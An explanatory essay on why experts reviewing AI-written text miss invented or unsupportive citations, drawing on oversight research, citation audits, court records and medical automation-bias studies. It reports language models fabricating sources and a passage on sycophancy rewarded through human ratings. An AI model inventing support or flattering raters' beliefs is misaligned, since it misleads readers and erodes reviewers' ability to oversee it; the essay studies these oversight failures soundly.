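# Why domain experts miss fabricated support in AI text they agree with

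## What an expert checks when reviewing AI text

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write literature reviews, legal briefs, clinical summaries and policy reports, often with references. Some of those references are to works that don't exist, or to real works that don't contain what the text attributes to them. The conclusion may still be right, since a model can learn a correct and widely held view from its training data and invent a source for it. Organisations often ask a specialist to read such text before anyone relies on it, and the specialist will often believe a sentence before looking at its reference.

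A *reviewer* here is a person whose task is to judge AI text before others use it, and an *expert* is a reviewer who knows the field well enough to judge many of its conclusions unaided. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats such work as part of human oversight, which it defines as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The overseer must be assigned the role and be able to intervene as well as watch. Oversight can aim to take over when the system fails, to detect its errors or, hardest of all, to achieve a better joint performance than person or machine alone. Reviewing text is mostly error detection, which according to the paper depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of finding them and how well the available interventions work. Anyone who opens the source can usually detect a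 fabricated reference, but someone who reads only the AI text sees nothing wrong.

*Fabricated support* is a source, quotation, figure or reasoning step that is offered as justification for a claim but does not exist or does not support the claim, whether or not the claim is true. The term implies no intent on the model's part. Some published definitions are narrower. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify references, counts a citation as hallucinated when no authoritative record matches its essential details, such as title, authors and year. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which deals with computing dissertations, also includes, as the third of its three levels, real papers cited with every bibliographic detail correct whose text does not support the claim.

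*Scalable oversight* is the set of methods that people or weaker AI systems use to judge the work of more capable AI systems. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as overseeing systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". It studies this problem through *sandwiching*, in which researchers pick a task that the model does better than an ordinary person but worse than a specialist. Non-specialists try to get reliable work out of the model, and specialists grade the result only at the end. The specialists' evaluation is the upper bound on the quality of supervision, and that bound is lower than it appears if specialists accept invented sources for conclusions they already hold. Bowman and colleagues' own experiment used multiple-choice questions with an answer key instead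 of expert graders, so it checked only whether the conclusions were right. The field is still largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

### Two questions about one sentence

A reviewer checking a cited claim needs to determine whether the conclusion is true and whether the cited evidence exists and supports it.

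*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a test for whether a source supports a statement. A passage *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". For example, a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's birth date (25 February 1943) and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968) supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out, although the reader has to do the subtraction. By design, the test doesn't measure whether the statement is true, so a passage with the wrong birth date could support a false age. If the reference for Harrison's age led to a page about the recording sessions that never mentions dates, the statement would fail the test, but a Beatles scholar would know it was right and move on.

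Experts can judge directly from their knowledge of the field whether a claim is true, but they can judge whether a source supports it only if they already know the source or open it. They do know many sources, and a cardiologist may well remember that a famous trial never measured the outcome the text attributes to it. But a feeling of recognition is a weak guide. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in scientific papers and found that the authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match any existing publication profile, which a specialist might notice. Where the names did match real people, though, those people had 68.8% more publications than the authors in a matched sample of real citations, so an expert is more likely to find their names familiar.

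Software has become good at checking whether a source exists. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) introduces CiteTracer, which retrieves bibliographic records and compares them with the reference field by field. On 807 fabricated citations from submissions that a machine-learning conference, ICLR 2026, had rejected without review, it flagged 796 as hallucinated and the other 11 as possible cases. *MuninAI* (2026) credits CiteTracer with separating this check from the question of whether the source supports the claim. Support is harder to check, and reliable methods for detecting real citations attached to claims the cited works do not make are still in development. Zhao and colleagues describe such citations as the more common problem. As programs take over the look-ups, experts are left with reading the cited works to see whether they support the claims.

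A reviewer cannot judge from the text and its sources whether a citation is faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model might instead answer from what it learned in training and attach a suitable source afterwards. If that source supports the claim, the citation is not fabricated support in the sense used here.

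### Why support matters when the conclusion is true

An invented reference does harm even when the claim it is attached to is true, partly because the same system can invent a source for a claim the reviewer doesn't know. She then has little except the reference to go on. If she never opens the sources for familiar claims, she also never learns how often the system invents them.

Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because papers cite them. A reader who looks up an invented reference may find such an entry and take it as evidence that the work exists. Authors also copy from earlier reference lists, and developers train new models on open-access papers that contain these references.

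Approval can also change the model. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that unreliable ratings risk rewarding output that only looks good, including misleading information and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they already think or want to hear. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that sycophancy might earn a reward because raters may endorse answers that match their own beliefs. A single rating covers both the conclusion and its support, so a rater who gives high marks to a true conclusion with an invented source also rewards the invention, unless some other check penalises it. How much this matters depends on how often raters open the sources.

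### Reasons for leaving a source closed

Psychologists have named several habits that could keep a reviewer from checking. *Confirmation bias*, as Nickerson (1998) uses the term in *Confirmation Bias*, means seeking or interpreting evidence in a way that favours what one already believes or expects. Here, that belief is the reviewer's *prior belief*, her view of the conclusion before she reads the AI text. *Automation bias* is following a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Complacency* is monitoring an automated system less closely than its actual error rate warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments with automated aids, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

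A reviewer can have more than one of these habits at once. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that even highly trained judges may assume that the model is extremely competent, and that this assumption is a prior belief too. Any of these habits can leave a source unopened, so the pattern of missed fabrications is more informative about the cause than a single miss. If prior belief about the conclusion is responsible, the misses should be concentrated among claims the reviewer believes. They should also appear among claims she doubts if she defers to the machine or has stopped paying attention.

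### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates how well people tell two kinds of item apart from how readily they raise an alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. For references, the hit rate *H* is the share of fabricated ones that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of sound ones that she flags by mistake. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Two quantities follow:

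*d'* = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

*Sensitivity*, *d'*, is how well an expert tells bad references from good ones. It is zero when she flags both at the same rate. The *criterion*, *c*, is how much suspicion she needs before she flags a reference, and a positive value means she is reluctant to flag.

A reviewer who flags 80% of fabricated references and 20% of sound ones has a sensitivity (*d'*) of 1.68 and a criterion (*c*) of 0, since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. If her criterion rises to 1 when she reads a text she agrees with, and her sensitivity stays the same, her hit rate drops to 44% and her false-alarm rate to 3%. She misses far more fabrications, even though she can still distinguish them from sound references as well as before. Anyone who counted only her misses would mistake her reluctance to flag references for a lack of skill, and might prescribe more training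 in the subject when she needs a reason to be suspicious.

The calculation assumes the reviewer has examined every reference. She also misses fabricated support when she never opens the cited source, and if she is short of time, this may be the more common kind of miss.

### One hundred claims

In an invented example that isolates the effect of unopened sources, a reviewer checks an AI text containing 100 claims, each with one reference. She believes 80 of the claims and doubts 20. In each group, 10% of the references are fabricated, so there are 8 fabricated references among the claims she believes and 2 among those she doubts. She opens 10% of the sources for claims she believes and 80% of those for claims she doubts. She recognises every fabricated source she opens and never flags a sound one.

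She opens 24 sources, 8 in the large group and 16 in the small one. On average, she catches 2.4 of the 10 fabrications, 0.8 in the large group and 1.6 in the small one. Of the 7.6 she misses, 7.2 support her own beliefs. The table compares her review with other arrangements, where any second reviewer checks the same 100 claims independently.

| Who checks | Sources opened | Fabrications left | Of these, under claims the first reviewer believes |
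|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer alone | 24 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| One reviewer choosing at random | 24 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| First reviewer, then a like-minded one | 24 + 24 | 6.56 | 6.48 |
| First reviewer, then one with opposite beliefs | 24 + 66 | 1.8 | 1.44 |
| The same pair, the second limited to 24 sources | 24 + 24 | 5.5 | 5.1 |

Random checking with equal effort also catches 2.4 fabrications, so the reviewer's habit of checking where she doubts doesn't reduce the number caught. The harm is that the fabrications she misses are concentrated under claims she believes. After she strikes out what she found, about 9% of the references under those claims are still fabricated, against about 2% under claims she doubts. In a field where most reviewers think alike, invented evidence would accumulate in favor of the prevailing view. The two methods catch the same number only if fabrication is equally common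 in both groups. If an expert tends to doubt claims that have bad references, checking where she doubts will catch more than checking at random.

A like-minded second reviewer adds little, because she opens few sources in the group where most of the fabrications remain. A reviewer with opposite beliefs reduces the number of remaining fabrications to 1.8, partly because she opens 66 sources. If she opened only 24, in the same proportions, she would leave about 5.5, roughly one fewer than the like-minded reviewer.

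The 10% checking rate is an assumption, but one measured figure is close. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Participants checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had at least one, or 9.77%. A check meant only holding the mouse over the citation number to see a web address. Participants rated the answers they checked as less trustworthy, which fits the idea that doubt prompts checking, but the correlation doesn't show which came first. The participants were lay users with no duty to review anything, so an appointed expert might check far more.

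There are four competing views of what experts do in practice. The first is that people who know a field notice bad support even when they accept the conclusion. The second is that agreement lowers scrutiny, so experts check least carefully the claims they most believe, as in the example. The third is that reviewers pay less attention when a system is usually right, whatever they think of the particular claim. The fourth is that training on human approval shapes AI writing towards whatever reviewers will accept, whether or not the support is sound.

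## Fabricated references that experts have signed or passed

Even experts who study AI can miss invented references. Maxim Topaz, an associate professor at Columbia University's School of Nursing, had studied AI for 15 years and leads a team that builds it for health care. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that he routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers. A few weeks after he submitted one of them, the journal asked about a reference to a source that did not exist. The tool had inserted the reference, and Topaz had not noticed. It also got through several layers of peer review before one editor caught it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. Neither account includes the claim that the reference was supposed to support, so it is unclear whether the reviewers agreed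 with that claim or even looked at the reference.

### The Hancock declaration

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford University communication professor who studies misinformation, has explained his case in much more detail. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, two plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against spreading deepfakes (realistic imitations of real people) to injure a political candidate or influence an election. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, filed a declaration by Hancock in the law's defense, and the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that it contained fabricated material. Hancock then admitted that it cited two nonexistent articles and named the wrong authors for a third, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude* (10 January 2025).

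Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes Hancock's explanation at length. He first listed his points in Word, typing "[cite]" in the notes for two paragraphs as a reminder to add a reference later. He then pasted the notes into GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked for a short paragraph based on them. He couldn't recall the exact prompts, but he believes the model treated the reminder as an instruction and replaced it with an invented reference. He pasted the result back into Word and edited the declaration extensively for substance. With the reminders gone, he overlooked both invented references and forgot to add the right ones. He knew the right ones well, since one was a 2021 article that he had co-written and had already cited two paragraphs earlier.

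His explanation fits an experiment on ten models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). When the prompt did not ask for references, none of 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. A stray "[cite]" may have worked as a request for references.

Hancock missed the invented references for two claims that he had drafted himself, and he told the court that he stood by those claims and the rest. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration even assuming the claims were accurate, because Hancock had signed it under penalty of perjury and the fake sources had destroyed his credibility with the court.

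His agreement may have led him to read only for substance. But he had also lost the reminder he relied on and, according to the order, skipped the citation software he normally uses for academic articles. Either lapse could have let the references through whether or not he agreed with the claims. Ellison's office also missed them. The opposing lawyers, who had good reason to look for faults, pointed them out.

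### Counts from the scientific literature

After his own near miss, Topaz looked for similar references in other people's papers. He and his colleagues published the results as a research letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026. They scanned 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical articles, covering January 2023 to 18 February 2026. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that those papers contained 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it indexes, and left out the other 23%.

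CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an automated system that looked up the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. When the two did not match, the system filtered out false alarms and then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four databases contained it. If the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else, they called it a reference error. The system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of its positive findings would be wrong.

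The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. That is about one in 24,000 of the references they checked, but the rate rose steeply:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 at the end of the year |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). That is roughly when papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have been published. But the audit could not establish the cause. According to Practical Neurology, the team acknowledged that deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) were other possible explanations. Some of the people who signed these papers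 may have known the references were fake. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated, and all 18 fit the article's narrow topic and were credited to real urologists.

However, 2,564 of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references. In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz said that many of these are probably honest mistakes. Review articles, which survey the evidence in a field, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. Reviews usually cite more works, which may explain some of the gap. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

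These figures are probably far too low. Topaz's team excluded references without an identifier, and may have missed many fabrications as a result, because an invented article has no identifier of its own. Zhao and colleagues, whose audit didn't need identifiers, got far higher numbers. They measured the share of references whose titles matched no known work, then subtracted the share that already failed to match before chatbots were widely used. For PubMed Central, they estimated 8,140 nonexistent references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Across PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review), they estimated 146,932 for all of 2025. Because the method only estimates a rate, it can't show which references are invented.

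*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports a third count of fabricated references, by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. They ran more than 4,000 publications from 2025 through the company's tool, and *Nature* checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, roughly seven times the rate in the *Lancet* audit for the same year, though the *Nature* sample covered all subjects, not just biomedicine.

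Not everyone who signed these papers was an experienced expert. Zhao and colleagues counted how much each paper's last author, often the senior one, had published by 2022. For papers with nonexistent references, that count was 27.4% lower than for comparable papers in PubMed Central and 62.1% lower on the preprint server arXiv. These less-published researchers may know their literature less well, or they may use AI more.

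### How many fabrications reviewers stop

Published papers contain only the fabrications that journals did not remove. To find out how many journals remove, Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references and checked the published version of each. They found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there, so reviewers and editors had evidently taken out few of them.

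That figure leaves out papers that journals rejected for good, since they have no published version to compare. Such rejections may be common. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to flag odd-looking references, then checks them by hand. Grounded AI's chief executive said the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which would mean that publishers catch a large share. He has a commercial interest in the comparison, but it fits Johnston's experience. If they are right, reviewers are better than the published record suggests, although much of the credit may belong to editors who search specifically for fake references rather than to specialists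 reading for content.

### Counts from the courts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. He is the subject of Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The database held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Bove reports that it held 1,459 by late May 2026. The legal software company Vaquill (2026) gives a total of 2,184 for 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

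When the list had just passed 1,400, Charlotin told Scientific American that new decisions had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*). The October total implies about 475 a quarter since then, though some additions may be older decisions.

Those totals are a poor measure of expert error. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves. The database also omits any invented case that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but did not write about.

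Experienced lawyers do appear in such records, though. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list of suspected and confirmed cases. It reached 100 entries on 28 October 2026, according to Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. The next entry concerned a senior crown prosecutor who had relied on a nonexistent precedent in the High Court. According to a Guardian report of 3 November, quoted in guestposter (2026), *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two senior judges called her explanation of how it got into the case "unsatisfactory".

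### From invented sources to real ones

Early chatbots wrote references from their training, much as a person might cite papers from memory. Most current tools search first and then write. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (aarontay, 2025) explains how a well-designed academic search tool can prevent almost all invented references. The tool retrieves passages from a fixed database and gives each one a unique code. The model cites passages only by their codes, and an ordinary program then confirms that each code belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces it with the full reference. The model never writes an author, title or year, so it cannot make one up. It can still attach a code to a sentence that the passage does not support.

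General web search offers less protection, because the web already contains references to works that don't exist. The blog post describes one such paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. When the blogger asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it, the chatbot replied that the paper existed and pointed to the web page of an article that cited it. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, so people may have invented the reference without AI.

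A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research systems with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Charlotin's database categorises invented and misrepresented case law separately, but one filing can contain both. For example, it lists a British immigration decision of November 2025 in which a lawyer had cited one invented case and misrepresented four real ones.

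Misrepresented sources are also harder to correct. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief that attributed nonexistent quotations to real decisions. After learning this, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. To correct the brief properly, he would have had to open the decisions and check the argument against them.

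It is uncertain how far the problem has shifted from invented sources to real ones that don't support the claims citing them. Zhao and colleagues count 146,932 invented citations but give no rate for unsupportive ones, so the two can't be compared. Invented references were still increasing in their data in 2025 and in the *Lancet* audit in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues suggest that search features may have contributed to the steep rise from mid-2024, because assistants that gather references automatically made it easier for authors to add citations they had not looked up. Better tools probably invent fewer references per answer, but more people use AI to write, and some of them use weaker tools.

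### Why the record cannot settle the cause

Authors normally sign only what they believe, as Hancock did with his two paragraphs, so nearly every honest mistake in a signed paper or brief will support a claim that the signer accepts, whatever made the signer miss it. Testing whether agreement lowers scrutiny also requires claims that the signer doubts, which published papers and court filings hardly ever contain. Peer reviewers sometimes doubt what they read, but the audits recorded neither their opinions of the claims nor which sources they opened.

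Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The reference was a garbled version of one of his preprints, with the wrong journal and an identifier that did not lead to his paper. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped find references and that the team had "independently reviewed and verified" them all. Despite that assurance, it is unknown whether anyone on the team had opened this one.

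Cabanac could spot the error because the work was supposedly his own. The same thing happened with an editorial by the editors of a higher education journal. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that at least nine of its 31 references were nonexistent or had the wrong authors or journals. Two scholars named in the reference list said they had not written the papers attributed to them, according to the outlet's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. Such errors come to light when the text reaches someone with unusual knowledge or, as with Hancock's declaration, a strong motive to find fault. An invented reference credited to an invented author is less likely to reach such a reader.

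Many reviewers may not check references at all, whatever they think of the claims. Topaz's team notes that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error of some kind, and concludes that checking references is not a standard part of peer review. Topaz thinks it is unreasonable to expect reviewers to verify every reference.

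## The view that expertise protects reviewers

A specialist brings her own knowledge to what she reads, so she should be harder than a novice to fool with fluent writing. The best recent evidence for this view comes from a dermatology study led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, which *Nature Medicine* published on 4 August 2026. Its two main experiments involved 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives the design and figures.

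### Skin diagnoses with written explanations

Each lay participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The researchers chose the images so that an AI classifier was right on ten and wrong on two. Every participant saw the classifier's answer and confidence level, and some also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images or a short written explanation.

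GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the explanations but did not make the diagnoses. The researchers gave it the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for that answer. Lay people were more easily swayed by these explanations than by anything else:

| What came with the AI's answer | Change in lay accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
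|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of various skin diseases. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. With its help, the accuracy of the physicians' first choice rose from 11.5% to about 33%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whichever form of explanation they saw.

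Because the two groups did different tasks, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which suggests that reliance depends on training and not just on the difficulty of the task.

Xu argues that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows. For a less experienced user, Xu says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. A lay person could easily take this as proof, because asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma. A physician who knows that benign moles can also be asymmetrical has reason to hesitate.

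The physicians' confidence ratings offer some support for this account. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation rose to 0.49, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. The explanations may have helped physicians recognise when their judgements were less reliable, but they did little for accuracy. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that physicians did best with a prediction alone, although the difference between this and a written explanation was not statistically significant in the preprint.

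### How steady the physicians were

The physicians' steady accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because it started at only 11.5% and so could fall by at most 11.5 points. The lay people's accuracy had much more room to fall, since it started near 70%.

A physician who could not tell good suggestions from bad ones and adopted 32% of them at random would still raise her overall accuracy from 11.5% to about 33%, as the real physicians did. On cases where the AI was wrong, her accuracy would fall by less than four points (32% of 11.5), assuming she found those cases no harder than the rest. Each physician saw only two or three such cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop that small. Measured accuracy also would not have changed if a physician had replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

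The comparison with students has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they got answers right only when the AI was right. But a student who ignored the AI and, unaided, also missed the cases the AI got wrong would count as deferential too. The deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0), but some of that gap may reflect diagnostic skill rather than resistance to the AI.

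Among the physicians themselves, years of practice had no significant relation to deference, although Columbia DBMI says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Their scores on a short reasoning test were significantly related to deference, with higher scorers deferring less. In one question, a patch of mold doubles in size every day and covers a whole loaf on day 40, and the physicians had to work out when it covered half. The answer is day 39, though day 20 is tempting. A habit of double-checking may therefore matter as well as medical knowledge.

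Xu and colleagues also report a weakness in the physicians' resistance. They randomly assigned some participants to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others to see the AI's first. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its diagnosis first. Xu calls this automation bias and recommends that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

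The evidence for this order effect is weak. The 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people. The difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics, and order did not significantly affect final accuracy. If the effect is real, though, reviewers of AI text normally work in the less favorable order, because they start from the AI's conclusion.

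### Radiologists and experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (*Radiology*, May 2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

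| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that he was surprised to find even highly experienced radiologists affected.

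*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to medical practice because the researchers simulated the system. They therefore measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, rather than to a tool in actual use.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 paper, reports an experiment in which experience gave fuller protection. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in the wall of a blood vessel) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those falsely marked scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they saw the marks. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage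 comes from only 30 readings.

Experience seems to reduce deference to a wrong answer, though the size of the effect varies widely. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies outside dermatology found that AI output misled medical experts too.

### When people already know the answer

Knowledge can also make oversight look more effective than it is. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. This suggested that people could get reliable answers from a system they could not simply trust. The researchers thought the participants' strategies, such as cross-examining the model, had helped.

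Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a simpler possible explanation, that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, participants were significantly less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one turn. A replication found the same pattern. This gives little reason to credit cross-examination with the success, though it doesn't show that cross-examination did any harm, because long conversations may have been more common on hard questions.

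A short calculation shows how well this strategy can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and always accepts the model's answer to the rest. If the model is right on a share *m* of both groups, then:

accuracy together = *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

gain over the model alone = *k*(1 − *m*)

A reviewer who knows 30% of the answers and accepts a model's answers to the rest will score 72% if the model is right 60% of the time. That is better than either would score alone, and she doesn't have to evaluate any arguments. If the model is right 95% of the time, her knowledge adds only 1.5 points.

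Recchia and colleagues conclude that the earlier success was probably due in part to people having knowledge the model lacked, and that this advantage shrinks as models improve. They ran their own two experiments on people without expertise in the subjects of the questions.

An expert has a larger *k* than a lay person, so on this account she is better protected against wrong answers. But that protection comes from knowing the answer and doesn't require her to read the model's reasons. Her success at picking right answers is therefore weak evidence of how well she would judge the support for them.

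### Authors who rejected AI research on their own questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which specialists judged the support in AI-written papers. The researchers took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public and gave each to an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments to produce a paper worthy of a leading conference. The original papers' authors graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

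Both reviewers criticized the link between evidence and conclusion. In one paper, the agent looked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal was usable. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example. David Africa reviewed the other paper, on the personas that language models adopt. He objected that the agent appeared to have hand-picked the traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular.

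This is the best evidence that experts can detect bad support, because a reader who asked only whether the conclusions sounded plausible could have missed these faults. But none of the evidence appears to have been invented. Kirgis and colleagues checked the agents' code and records and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data. The agents reported weak evidence honestly, often with heavy caveats, so the reviewers could find the faults by reading the paper.

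AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. Each agent could send drafts to a second AI that saw only the finished paper, and that AI never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Because both papers were bad, we can't tell whether it judged them well or would have rejected any paper. The human experts were better at setting priorities. They treated the hand-picked and synthetic examples as among the most serious faults, while the AI reviews listed them alongside many minor complaints.

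The human reviewers were also unusual in that they had spent months on the same questions, knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Nguyen and colleagues had set out to design a detector, so Nguyen may well have doubted a paper that called part of the search hopeless. An ordinary peer reviewer has a few hours and knows less about the question. NeurIPS, the conference where the original authors had submitted their papers, tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line.

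### Right conclusions with invented support

In the medical experiments, the AI's error was a wrong conclusion, and the evidence against it was in plain view. A physician who doubts a diagnosis can look at the photograph again, but a reviewer of a literature summary has to open the source to see the evidence.

According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V's written explanations in the dermatology study also rarely named signs that were absent from the image. More often, they cited features that were unclear or only partly present. Such explanations can be poor support, but they are easier to check than an invented trial because the reader can compare them with the image.

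One part of the study comes close to the problem of a true conclusion with bad support. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness, and their ratings show which cases had a correct AI answer but a poor explanation. In those cases, lay people gained more from written explanations than from heat maps or similar images, but for physicians, the differences were not significant.

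But the study scored physicians on whether their diagnosis was correct. A physician who accepted the right diagnosis without reading the explanation scored the same as one who read it and saw that it was poor. For each image, physicians gave diagnoses, a confidence rating and an opinion on referral, none of which would show whether they had noticed a poor explanation.

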